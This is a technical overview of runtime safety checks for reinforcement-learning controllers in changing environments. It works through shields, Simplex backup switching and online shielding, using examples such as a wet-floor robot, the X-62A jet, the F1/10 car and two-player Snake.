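# Runtime safety checking for reinforcement learning systems in changing environments

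## What a runtime safety check is and why a changing system needs one

Runtime safety checking means computing, while a machine is operating, whether its current state or next action is safe enough. Engineers use it mainly for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They can also try to prove such a controller safe before deploying it, but the proof applies only to one controller in one description of its surroundings. If a floor later gets wet, a brake wears down, or the controller keeps learning, the proof no longer applies to the system in use. A check made during operation can account for such changes, provided its description of the surroundings stays up to date. Many of these checks use only the state and the proposed action, so they also work for controllers that weren't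 trained by reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning, safety properties and model checking

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, which in current systems is usually a neural network. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method does not by itself guarantee safety. An agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of them will do harm. Even when it stops exploring and relies on what it has learned, it may still choose an unsafe action.

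The setting is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a)(s′) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Once a policy specifies which action to take in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone.

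A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "the robot never enters these states". A requirement with a time limit, such as "the drone must reach its target within 30 minutes", is also a safety property, because any violation can be detected after a finite flight. A standard construction adds the relevant history to the state, so that the property can be expressed by marking some states as unsafe. "The drone eventually arrives" is a liveness property, because no finite flight can show that it is false.

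Engineers often cannot guarantee absolute safety. A drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, so engineers accept a small probability of failure and set a limit on it. They compute that probability with probabilistic model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The user writes a compact description of the model, and the program expands it into an explicit list of states and transitions. It then solves a system of equations that relates the value of each state to the values of its successors. The program returns either the probability itself or a yes or no answer to whether it is below the limit. The overview *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the mature general-purpose programs.

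### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right. Going left leads to a risky state, such as a skid near a staircase, with probability 0.1, and going right leads there with probability 0.5. Otherwise the robot passes safely. From the risky state, even the best possible recovery fails with probability 0.2, in which case the robot falls.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as follows:

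risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) · Pmin(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′

Here h is the horizon, the number of steps that the check looks ahead, and Pmin(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the steps that remain. The word "lowest" matters. The formula assumes that after this one action the robot will behave as safely as it can, so an action counts as dangerous only if good behaviour afterwards cannot repair it. For the junction the sum has one term that is not zero:

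risk(left) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
risk(right) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

With a limit of 0.05, the check blocks "right" and allows "left". Users can set up such a check in a few lines of code with TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer's Python library. In their example, the user names a model file, asks for the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and sets the limit at 0.05. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts, and stores the results in a table, so each later check is only a lookup.

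Now the floor gets wet, so "left" leads to the risky state with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. The other numbers stay the same.

| Action | Chance of risky state, dry | Risk, dry | Chance of risky state, wet | Risk, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The stored table still lists a risk of 0.02 for "left" and allows it, but a fresh check with the new probability finds no action under the limit.

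Running the model checker again would not have been enough, because with the old value of 0.1 it would return 0.02 again. As Könighofer and colleagues stress, the guarantee is always relative to the model, and a shield cannot protect against a danger that the model leaves out. The model does not have to be perfect, however. "Left" crosses the limit when its chance of a skid exceeds 0.25, so a rough estimate leads to the correct verdict if it falls on the correct side of 0.25.

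### Changes in the environment, the policy and the safety model

The wet floor is an environment change, meaning that the same action now has a different effect. A policy update changes the controller through further learning. A model update revises the safety model, which is the description of the environment that the check uses. These changes can occur separately, and they affect a guarantee in different ways.

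A proof about a fixed policy in a fixed MDP covers only the Markov chain that the two produce together, so it may no longer hold if either changes. A policy that always goes left has a 0.02 chance of a fall on the dry floor and a 0.08 chance on the wet floor, even though the neural network's weights are the same. If the floor stays dry but the robot keeps learning, it may find that going right is quicker and brings more reward, and its chance of a fall then rises to 0.10. The change can also be gradual. On the dry floor, a policy that goes left with probability q has a 0.10 − 0.08q chance of a fall, which stays within the limit of 0.05 only while q is at least 0.625. A slow drift in the policy can therefore push the risk past the limit even if no single update looks alarming.

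The table of risks is less fragile in this respect because its entries do not depend on which policy the robot follows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes this independence part of its definition of a shield. Other checks predict what the current policy will do next, so they can stop being valid when the policy changes.

Updating the model changes which actions the safety check allows, even though the robot and its surroundings stay the same. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a fixed environment whose states and possible transitions are known from the start, but whose transition probabilities are not. The method estimates these probabilities from experience and revises the shield as the estimates improve. Because the estimates contain errors, *Robust Shielding for Safe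 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single best estimate with a robust MDP, a set of possible models that contains the true one with a chosen level of confidence.

This kind of caution can rule out acceptable actions. Suppose the data put the chance of a skid on the dry floor between 0.05 and 0.3. In the worst case, "left" has a risk of 0.06, so the robot is not allowed to take it, although the true risk is 0.02. More data will narrow the range, but the confidence level holds only for a fixed MDP. If the floor gets wet, the chance of a skid changes, and a thousand observations from the dry floor will only have made the robot more certain of an estimate that is no longer correct.

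### What verification before deployment can do in 2026

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) shows that engineers are far from having a practical way to prove, before deployment, that a controller is safe on every floor it might meet. The survey separates step-wise verification, which concerns a single decision, from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. A typical step-wise question is whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a given margin of error. Tools for such questions are mature, but they do not model the environment, and a policy that passes at every step can still fail through errors that build up.

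Multi-step verification addresses that failure, but the number of situations to examine grows so fast that scale is the main obstacle. Most methods also assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated. Marzari and colleagues list dynamics that drift over time as an open problem.

A neural network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify when the claim must hold across a whole region of states. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the benchmarks used in a yearly competition of verification tools. One benchmark includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the claims to be checked concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. Another involves checking whether a safety certificate, a function whose properties prove a control system safe, holds everywhere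 in a bounded region of states. Its nine control tasks have between two and six state variables, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

Time is the other constraint. For one set of benchmarks, the organisers drew on 60,000 questions about the robustness of six image classifiers. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had attempted them with a limit of 1,000 seconds each and left 2,994 undecided, including 14 per cent of those for one network. A robot that acts several times a second could not wait for answers to the harder questions. Approximation can be much faster. In a comparison that Marzari and colleagues reproduce, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs for which a collision-avoidance network fails, while a probabilistic one covered about 90 per cent of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. However, the probabilistic method does not give a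 proof that covers every case.

### Whether deployed systems should go on learning

Operators could avoid policy updates by freezing the policy on the day of deployment, and most do. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper, argue that this is a mistake wherever the system still receives a usable reward signal and its environment is too complex to master in advance. They name four reasons why the conditions of training do not last:

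- The agent's own actions change its environment, as when a recommendation system shifts the tastes of its users.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons or worn hardware.
- The goals change, for instance through new regulations.
- Situations arise that never occurred in training.

A change of goals also affects safety checks. If a regulator adds to the list of forbidden states, the old table of risks is out of date even though the environment itself hasn't changed.

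Their evidence comes largely from commercial systems. Cursor Tab, a program that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from users' reactions in cycles of one and a half to two hours. An updated version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn during operation and gained more than $30 million a year in revenue. In Behdin and colleagues' simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, the frozen policy fails as friction builds up, but the one that keeps learning does not.

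A policy needs safety checks during operation whether it is frozen or keeps learning. The argument for freezing is that engineers can test a frozen policy exhaustively and know its limits. Behdin and colleagues reply that the environment changes anyway, so a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This shows that freezing is not safe, but not that learning is safer. The commercial cases cannot settle the question, because an unwelcome code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, while a bad move by a robot arm may do much more harm. Lyft's engineers remarked on how hard it is to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and they tested theirs at length before the worldwide launch. Behdin and colleagues also recommend that operators monitor safety constraints continuously and keep a fallback policy ready.

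### Monitors, shields and fallback controllers

Runtime checks differ in how they respond to a bad result. A monitor raises an alarm but does not change the action. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a program that observes an execution step by step and gives a verdict on what has happened so far, which may be "inconclusive". It can work without a model of the system. At the junction, a monitor could count skids and raise an alarm after eight in twenty passes instead of the expected two, but the robot would already have skidded eight times. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) contrasts this passive role with enforcement, which anticipates incorrect behaviour and counters it before it happens.

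A shield is an enforcer of that kind. It can wait until the policy has chosen and replace an unsafe action with a safe one, or it can act before the choice and offer the policy only the actions that pass. On the wet floor, no action passes. TempestPy's shield that acts before the choice then permits the least unsafe action, which is "left", at 0.08, so the robot does what the outdated table would have let it do. But the fresh check also detects that the limit no longer holds, and a designer can use that information to make the robot brake, stop or call for help.

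Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk of a run. If the robot meets the same dry junction ten times and goes left each time, its chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, even though every decision passed the check. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and allow every safe policy. In their example, a coin toss leads to one of two rooms, each with one action that is certain to end badly, and the total limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room has a 0.5 chance of ending badly, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end badly. The shield's decision can depend only on the room the agent has entered, so it must either block a safe policy or risk allowing an unsafe one.

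A backup controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one fails a check. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a basic version, in which a filter predicts the state one time step ahead under the main controller's proposed input. If the predicted state is in a safe set, the filter passes the input unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's input to the spacecraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that engineers can compute the safe set in advance, or the system can predict its path under the backup controller during operation and check whether that path stays safe.

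A fallback that stops the robot before it turns at the junction would give the shield the option it lacked, but the fallback has to work on the wet floor. If engineers verified the braking routine on dry tiles, that verification no longer holds, and neither do the other guarantees they established for a dry floor.

### When the check runs and what it costs

Some systems run a safety check at every control step, and others only when a decision calls for one. This determines how much time is available for each check. A controller that acts ten times a second has less than a tenth of a second, whereas a robot that spends three seconds in a corridor before a junction has three seconds to analyse the turn. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) points out that an enforcer generally cannot pause the environment while it computes.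 It describes on-demand analysis as a way to avoid tables that would be too large to compute or store, or that a changing environment would make useless. The on-demand method it discusses has no upper bound on its computing time, so it suits agents that can safely wait.

Faster checks therefore require more preparation before deployment. With a table, each check takes almost no time, but the long computation has to start again whenever the model changes. Both the checking time and the preparation time depend on the number of state variables. Six variables with ten possible values each give a million states, and a seventh raises that to ten million. Volk and colleagues' example, a board game, has 90 states with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each. The full version, with four kinds, four pieces of each and a longer path for the opposing raven, has about 22,500. Könighofer and colleagues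 wrote in 2025 that shielding methods could handle billions of states, but TempestPy, which lists every state individually, is limited to small models.

Looking further ahead also takes more computation, though in the standard method for MDPs the computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. A short horizon can miss a danger that lies beyond it. Over an infinite horizon, anything that has a small fixed probability of going wrong at every step will eventually go wrong, so the check may reject every action.

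The remaining drawbacks affect the task itself. A false alarm stops a safe action, as with the robot that may not go left because it has too little data. Obeying the check can also reduce performance, and how much depends heavily on the limit. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages among buildings in gusty wind, with shields that looked 20 steps ahead. Under a limit of zero, the drone flew all the way around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. Under limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and received more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

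## Switching to a backup controller: the X-62A jet and a model racing car

In a Simplex architecture, a second controller takes over the whole machine and gives it back once the danger has passed, whereas a shield replaces only single actions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) credits the design to Sha and colleagues, who described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for vehicles and drones that contain large general-purpose AI models, and relies on a Simplex architecture to keep them safe in operation.

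### The switching rule

A Simplex architecture has three parts. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller, which many papers call the baseline controller, performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A decision module chooses between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

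In every control period, the decision module predicts the next state and checks whether it is in a safe set, as the spacecraft-docking filter does. The safe set here consists of the states from which the backup controller could still keep the machine safe. Once the backup controller takes over, it keeps control until the machine is out of danger.

The decision module needs more than a safe next state before it lets a command through. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that machines have inertia, so a controller that waits until the next state is unsafe may act too late. Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and its controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The cart needs v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, and it travels 0.2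 metres in each period at full speed. If it continues for one more period from 1.1 metres away, it will be 0.9 metres from the wall, where it hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. The decision module may therefore let the cart continue only if it is at least 1.2 metres from the wall.

If the floor gets wet and the brakes work half as well, the stopping distance doubles and the cart has to brake from 2.2 metres. A decision module that still uses the dry-floor distance switches to the backup controller a metre too late. A policy update does not invalidate the switching rule, just as it did not invalidate the table of risks at the junction. Engineers can therefore replace the advanced controller without changing the rule, and a variant called Neural Simplex retrains that controller during operation.

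A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring a machine back to normal operation. If engineers overestimate this region, the switch to the backup controller comes too late, and if they underestimate it, the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. A decision module that always chose the backup would be safe, as Musau and colleagues note, but the machine would never benefit from the better-performing controller.

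### The X-62A and its fixed limits

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified to test experimental flight controls at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Machine-learned agents flew it in 12 tests in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). In September 2023, such an agent flew it in a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Across 21 test flights, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

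The team did not change the core safety system, which dates from the late 1990s. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, the system monitors over 200 limits on the aircraft's flight. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

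Because of that delay, the limits are set well inside what the aircraft can withstand. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that the test system confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The arrangement has the parts of a Simplex architecture, but its backup is an automatic stabiliser followed by the pilot, whose actions no one can verify in advance. Because the limits apply to the aircraft and not to the software that flies it, they remained valid while engineers rewrote that software. Gray rated every test as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

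Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence of how the agents flew on those days, but little evidence of how well the switch or the automatic trips would have worked if an agent had behaved badly at close range.

### Run time assurance and its hazards

Aviation engineers call this family of methods run time assurance. One example is an automatic system, in service with the Air Force since 2014, that prevents fighters from hitting the ground when their pilots are short of oxygen (Defense Daily, *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*). Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three designs. A switching system carries out a planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched system keeps control for longer, until the aircraft meets set criteria. A filter makes small corrections to the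 advanced controller's commands.

They analysed the hazards of a filter for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the plan, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human. The filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a permitted area. If the filter fails, the aircraft still has its safety trips and, after those, a safety pilot.

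Their method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for accidents that arise from interactions between parts, including people, even when no component breaks. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in it, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The command comes in the wrong situation.
- It does not come when the situation calls for it.
- It lasts too long or not long enough.
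- It comes too early or too late.

They then work out how each failure could occur and write a safety requirement to prevent it. A correct evasive turn that begins two seconds late counts as a hazard here, although testing the turn alone would not reveal the problem. The analysis covers the ground station and the lead aircraft as well as the neural network and the filter. It produced requirements for a system that did not yet exist, so it is not evidence that such a system works.

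The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here x is the aircraft's state, u_des is the command the network outputs, and u is the command the aircraft receives. The certificate h is a control barrier function, which is zero or positive in safe states, and ḣ is its rate of change under command u. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. If α(h) = 0.5h, then h may fall by at most 50 per second when it is 100, at most 5 per second when it is 10, and not at all at the boundary. The filter therefore leaves the network's commands unchanged in the middle of the safe region and restricts them more towards the edge.

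Choosing h raises the same problem as the cart and the wall. A wingman may still be at the permitted distance from its leader but closing so fast that no command can prevent a collision. The engineers have to define h so that this state counts as unsafe.

A filter of this type has since flown on the X-62A, though not with a learned agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in September 2024 in which a human pilot gave the commands and, in some tests, deliberately pushed against the safety limits. The filter passed all 14 test points. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a filter with reinforcement learning in simulation. A network trained by reinforcement learning steered a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and the filter turned it away. Jäger and colleagues object that filters can produce jerky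 commands near the boundary, where small fluctuations turn the constraint on and off. They also object that conflicting constraints can leave the optimisation problem without a solution.

### Comparing flight with simulation

The Have Remy project examined whether agents behave in the air as they did in simulation. During flights in late 2025, an agent on the X-62A evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile without help from the pilot, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes billions of simulated training missions and over 100 test points in the air. The company also tested algorithms that measure how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its simulated performance.

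Such a comparison acts as a monitor. A growing mismatch would suggest that the simulation no longer describes the aircraft, which would cast doubt on any safety argument based on the simulation. Lockheed Martin reports no mismatch figures or alarm threshold, so the value of these algorithms as a safety check is unknown.

Engineers reproduced the agent's in-flight behaviour in their simulator, corrected the agent on the ground and loaded the new version onto the aircraft within hours, so the tests are not evidence of learning in flight. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear from the company's announcement whether the team went through this cycle many times or only once.

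Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes tests later in 2026 in which an agent completed 27 intercepts of a real jet over eight flights. The agent used live infrared data, a harder input than the simulated target positions used before. In April the school also tested new safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Tinker Air Force Base. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that by July agents were also flying converted standard F-16s with a human supervising.

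### The F1/10 car and its reachable set

The F1/10 is an open-source, one-tenth-scale car with cameras, a laser scanner and a small onboard computer. A car between two walls can't keep the wide margins that a test aircraft can, so Musau and colleagues calculate where the car could go next.

Twenty times a second, their decision module computes the car's reachable set, which contains every position, speed and heading that the car could have within the next second if it held the proposed command. The module uses a model with four state variables and a few constants that the researchers fitted to measured drives, and it encloses every state the model allows with a chain of boxes. It does the same for the other cars on the track, assuming that they keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes overlap a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, the backup controller takes over. The advanced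 controller returns only after its proposals have been safe for 1.5 seconds. The researchers chose the one-second horizon after measuring how long the car takes to stop from speeds below 1.5 metres per second.

The calculation has a budget of 25 milliseconds, half of the control period. It uses an anytime algorithm, which produces a coarse answer first and refines it until the deadline:

1. The first round divides the second into 10 steps and computes one box for each. The boxes are larger than necessary, so a verdict of "safe" is already reliable. A verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm, because a large box can touch a wall that the car would miss.
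2. The next round halves the time step and computes 20 smaller boxes, which fit the car's possible paths more closely. Further rounds use 40, 80 and so on.
3. Each round takes about twice as long as the one before. The program estimates whether another will fit into the remaining time and stops if it will not, so it never relies on a half-finished round.

On the car's own computer, the check took about 10 milliseconds on average, and at most 0.03 per cent of checks missed the deadline. With a 10-millisecond deadline, up to 1.6 per cent missed it. The car runs ordinary Linux, which cannot guarantee that a task finishes on time.

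Musau and colleagues tested the system with three advanced controllers, none of them trained by reinforcement learning. They ran each controller in simulation at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and with two field sizes. For every combination, they did five one-minute runs without switching and five with it, which makes 60 runs of each kind per controller.

| Advanced controller | Origin | Runs with a collision, no switching | Runs with a collision, switching |
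|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracker | Hand-designed rule that follows the centre line | 34 | 0 |
| Camera network | Neural network trained to imitate the path tracker | 41 | 12 |
| Gap follower | Hand-designed rule that steers into the widest gap | 6 | 10 |

Switching eliminated the path tracker's collisions and most of the camera network's, but it made the gap follower's results worse. The gap follower crashed ten times with switching, all at the lowest speed and in settings where it had not crashed without switching.

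The backup controller is the most likely weak point. It is a slower version of the gap follower that stops when an obstacle comes within half a metre, and nobody has verified it. Musau and colleagues say that their guarantee covers the reachable set, not the whole architecture. The car can still get into a state from which every path ends in a collision. A much longer horizon eliminated all collisions in later runs, but the backup controller then drove far more of the time. Even with the one-second horizon, the check accepted only 19 to 38 per cent of the camera network's commands at 1.5 metres per second.

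The researchers also tested how much change the model can handle by replacing its fixed constants with ranges that can represent different track conditions. When the car knew its exact position, the camera network drove 80 per cent of the time with either no uncertainty or 10 per cent uncertainty. With 30 per cent uncertainty, it drove 45 per cent of the time. When the car had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network drove less than 2 per cent of the time with 45 per cent uncertainty. Designers can thus allow for a modest change in the environment with almost no reduction in the network's driving time, but a range wide enough for every floor would prevent the network from driving. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the unsafe states, is an alternative, but it usually takes much more computation.

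### Black-Box Simplex and the stored plan

Verifying a capable backup controller is difficult, and there is no standard way to construct one for machines with nonlinear dynamics. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this problem with their Black-Box Simplex architecture, which checks one concrete plan at a time and allows for errors in both controllers.

At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The backup controller then makes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside or aircraft flying in separate circles. For the cart, the plan could be one more period at full speed followed by full braking. The decision module simulates the plan. If the whole plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the advanced controller's command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries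 out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

The proof of safety starts with a stored plan that is safe from the current state onwards. The decision module either keeps this plan or replaces it with another that has just passed the check. After the module carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is safe from the next state onwards. So if the machine starts with a safe plan, it has one at every later step, whatever the two controllers do. The proof assumes that the decision module is correct and that its model covers every disturbance that can occur, including a wet floor.

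A second theorem concerns performance. The advanced controller stays in charge throughout if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module always recognises it.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one test, 12 robots crossed a circle, and both controllers used numerical optimisation. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and the robots never came closer to each other than 1.724 units, just above the limit of 1.7. In another test with seven robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

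The other case used simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The advanced controller was an autopilot, and the backup controller was a set of neural networks that earlier researchers had made by compressing a very large table of collision-avoidance advice for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart, above the 1,500-foot minimum. With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks alone forced the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their direct routes. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet.

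Such narrow margins are possible because the simulated aircraft follow the model exactly. A gust of wind could use up half a foot at once. Computing time is also an obstacle, because the controllers choose new commands every two seconds. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds if it simulated them one after another. A late check would not endanger the aircraft, since they would follow the stored plan, but the advanced controller would not control them during that time.

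### Safe regions prepared in advance

Fixed limits need almost no computing time, and a generous limit tolerates some environment change without any model update. If the cart may never come within 3 metres of a wall, it can stop on both the dry floor and the wet one. But it can never enter a corridor 5 metres wide, even at walking pace, and the limit does not detect when the floor has become too slippery to stop within 3 metres. A computed prediction accounts for the current speed and surroundings, so it interferes less, but it depends on a model and has to finish on time. Neither the F1/10 car nor Black-Box Simplex revises its model during operation. Musau and colleagues leave that to future work.

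Jäger and colleagues seek a compromise by doing the slow calculation beforehand. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Its two backup controllers are versions of the same path-tracking rule, for speeds of 1 and 1.5 metres per second. How well they recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so for each controller and each narrow range of curvature, a program computes the region from which the robot can return to the path without exceeding the 1-metre limit. This takes about 100 minutes per controller.

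The robot estimates which curvatures lie ahead and takes the intersection of the corresponding regions. On a nearly straight stretch, it leaves out the regions for sharp bends, so the permitted region grows. The decision module accepts a command if at least one backup controller could recover from the predicted state. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, this check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, in a control period of 50 milliseconds. Having two backup controllers instead of one helped slightly. In simulation, the robot strayed an average of 0.44 metres from the path before a switch with both, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with either one alone.

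To test the guarantee, the researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering while the robot was driving. In thousands of simulated runs using the proof's equations, predicting one control period ahead kept the robot inside the 1-metre margin, with a largest deviation of 0.982 metres. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray between 5 and 11 metres. The equations leave out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. With a prediction of ten periods, each backup controller kept the robot inside the margin on its own, but the two together failed three times, by up to 11 centimetres. Every configuration stayed inside the margin only when the prediction covered 15 periods, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres. The researchers found that number by experiment, so the 1-metre margin on the real robot is supported by tests rather than by the proof.

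They also tested a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person steering the robot by hand. In three runs on an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 12 periods, it needed about one short intervention per run and stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The prepared regions cover any change in curvature within the planned range, but not wet pavement. To cover that, the engineers would have to add wheel slip to the equations and repeat the calculation, which already takes 100 minutes with only two state variables.

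## Checking only the decisions that come up: two-player Snake

Preparing safe regions in advance, as for the delivery robot, means analysing situations that the machine may never meet. A robot that chooses its route only at junctions can instead check the options at the next junction while it travels down the corridor. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests this method, called online shielding, on a two-player version of the computer game Snake.

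Each player steers a snake through a maze and can turn only at crossings. A player wins by eating all the apples of its colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. A learning agent controls one snake, and an agent trained beforehand controls the opponent. The shield must keep the learning agent's snake from crashing into the opponent or its own body.

### From one crossing to the next

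The check runs while the snake is in a corridor:

1. The snake leaves a crossing. It cannot choose again until it reaches the next one, so the shield starts computing.
2. The shield builds a small MDP of the near future. The model starts from the current positions, includes every route the opponent could take in the meantime, and continues for a fixed number of steps, the horizon, after the next crossing. The probabilities of the opponent's turns come from a behaviour model that the designers supply in advance.
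3. For each turn available at the next crossing, the model checker Storm computes the lowest probability of a crash within the horizon. As at the robot's junction, "lowest" means that the agent plays as safely as it can afterwards.
4. If the opponent chooses a new corridor before the snake arrives, and enough time remains, the shield repeats the calculation from the new positions. It can reuse values from the earlier calculation, and a turn that had no risk at all needs no new check.
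5. The snake arrives. The shield blocks the turns that are too risky, and the agent chooses among the rest.

Suppose the opponent will enter the left-hand corridor with probability 0.3 and the right-hand one with probability 0.7. If the opponent is on the left, turning left ends in a crash half the time. If the opponent is on the right, turning right ends in a crash one time in ten, because that corridor has more exits. The risk is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for turning left and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for turning right, so right is safer. If the opponent then enters the right-hand corridor, the risk becomes 0 for turning left and 0.10 for turning right, so left is safer. Without step 4, the shield would still use the risks calculated before the opponent moved.

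### Relative and absolute limits

The blocking rule comes from an earlier method that calculates every risk in advance. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow an action a if

δ · p(a) ≤ p_best

Here p(a) is the probability of a violation within the horizon after action a, p_best is the lowest such probability among the available actions, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. The safest action always passes because δ · p_best cannot exceed p_best, so the agent always has at least one action left. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 all actions pass. Designers can change δ during operation without new model checking, and Jansen and colleagues lower it temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

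An absolute limit, such as the 0.05 at the robot's junction, may leave no action at all, in which case Könighofer and colleagues' shield allows the safest one. The two rules give different results at that junction:

| Floor | Risk of left | Risk of right | Relative rule, δ = 0.5 | Absolute limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.02 | 0.10 | Allows left | Allows left |
| Wet | 0.08 | 0.10 | Allows both | Allows neither, so the robot goes left as the safest option |

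The relative rule becomes more permissive when the floor gets wet, because it only compares the actions with one another. It can also be too strict. If one action has no risk, p_best is zero and the rule blocks every action that has any risk, even a one-in-a-million risk. Heck and colleagues found this in their tests, where every environment had a policy with no risk, so the rule blocked all risky choices whatever the value of δ.

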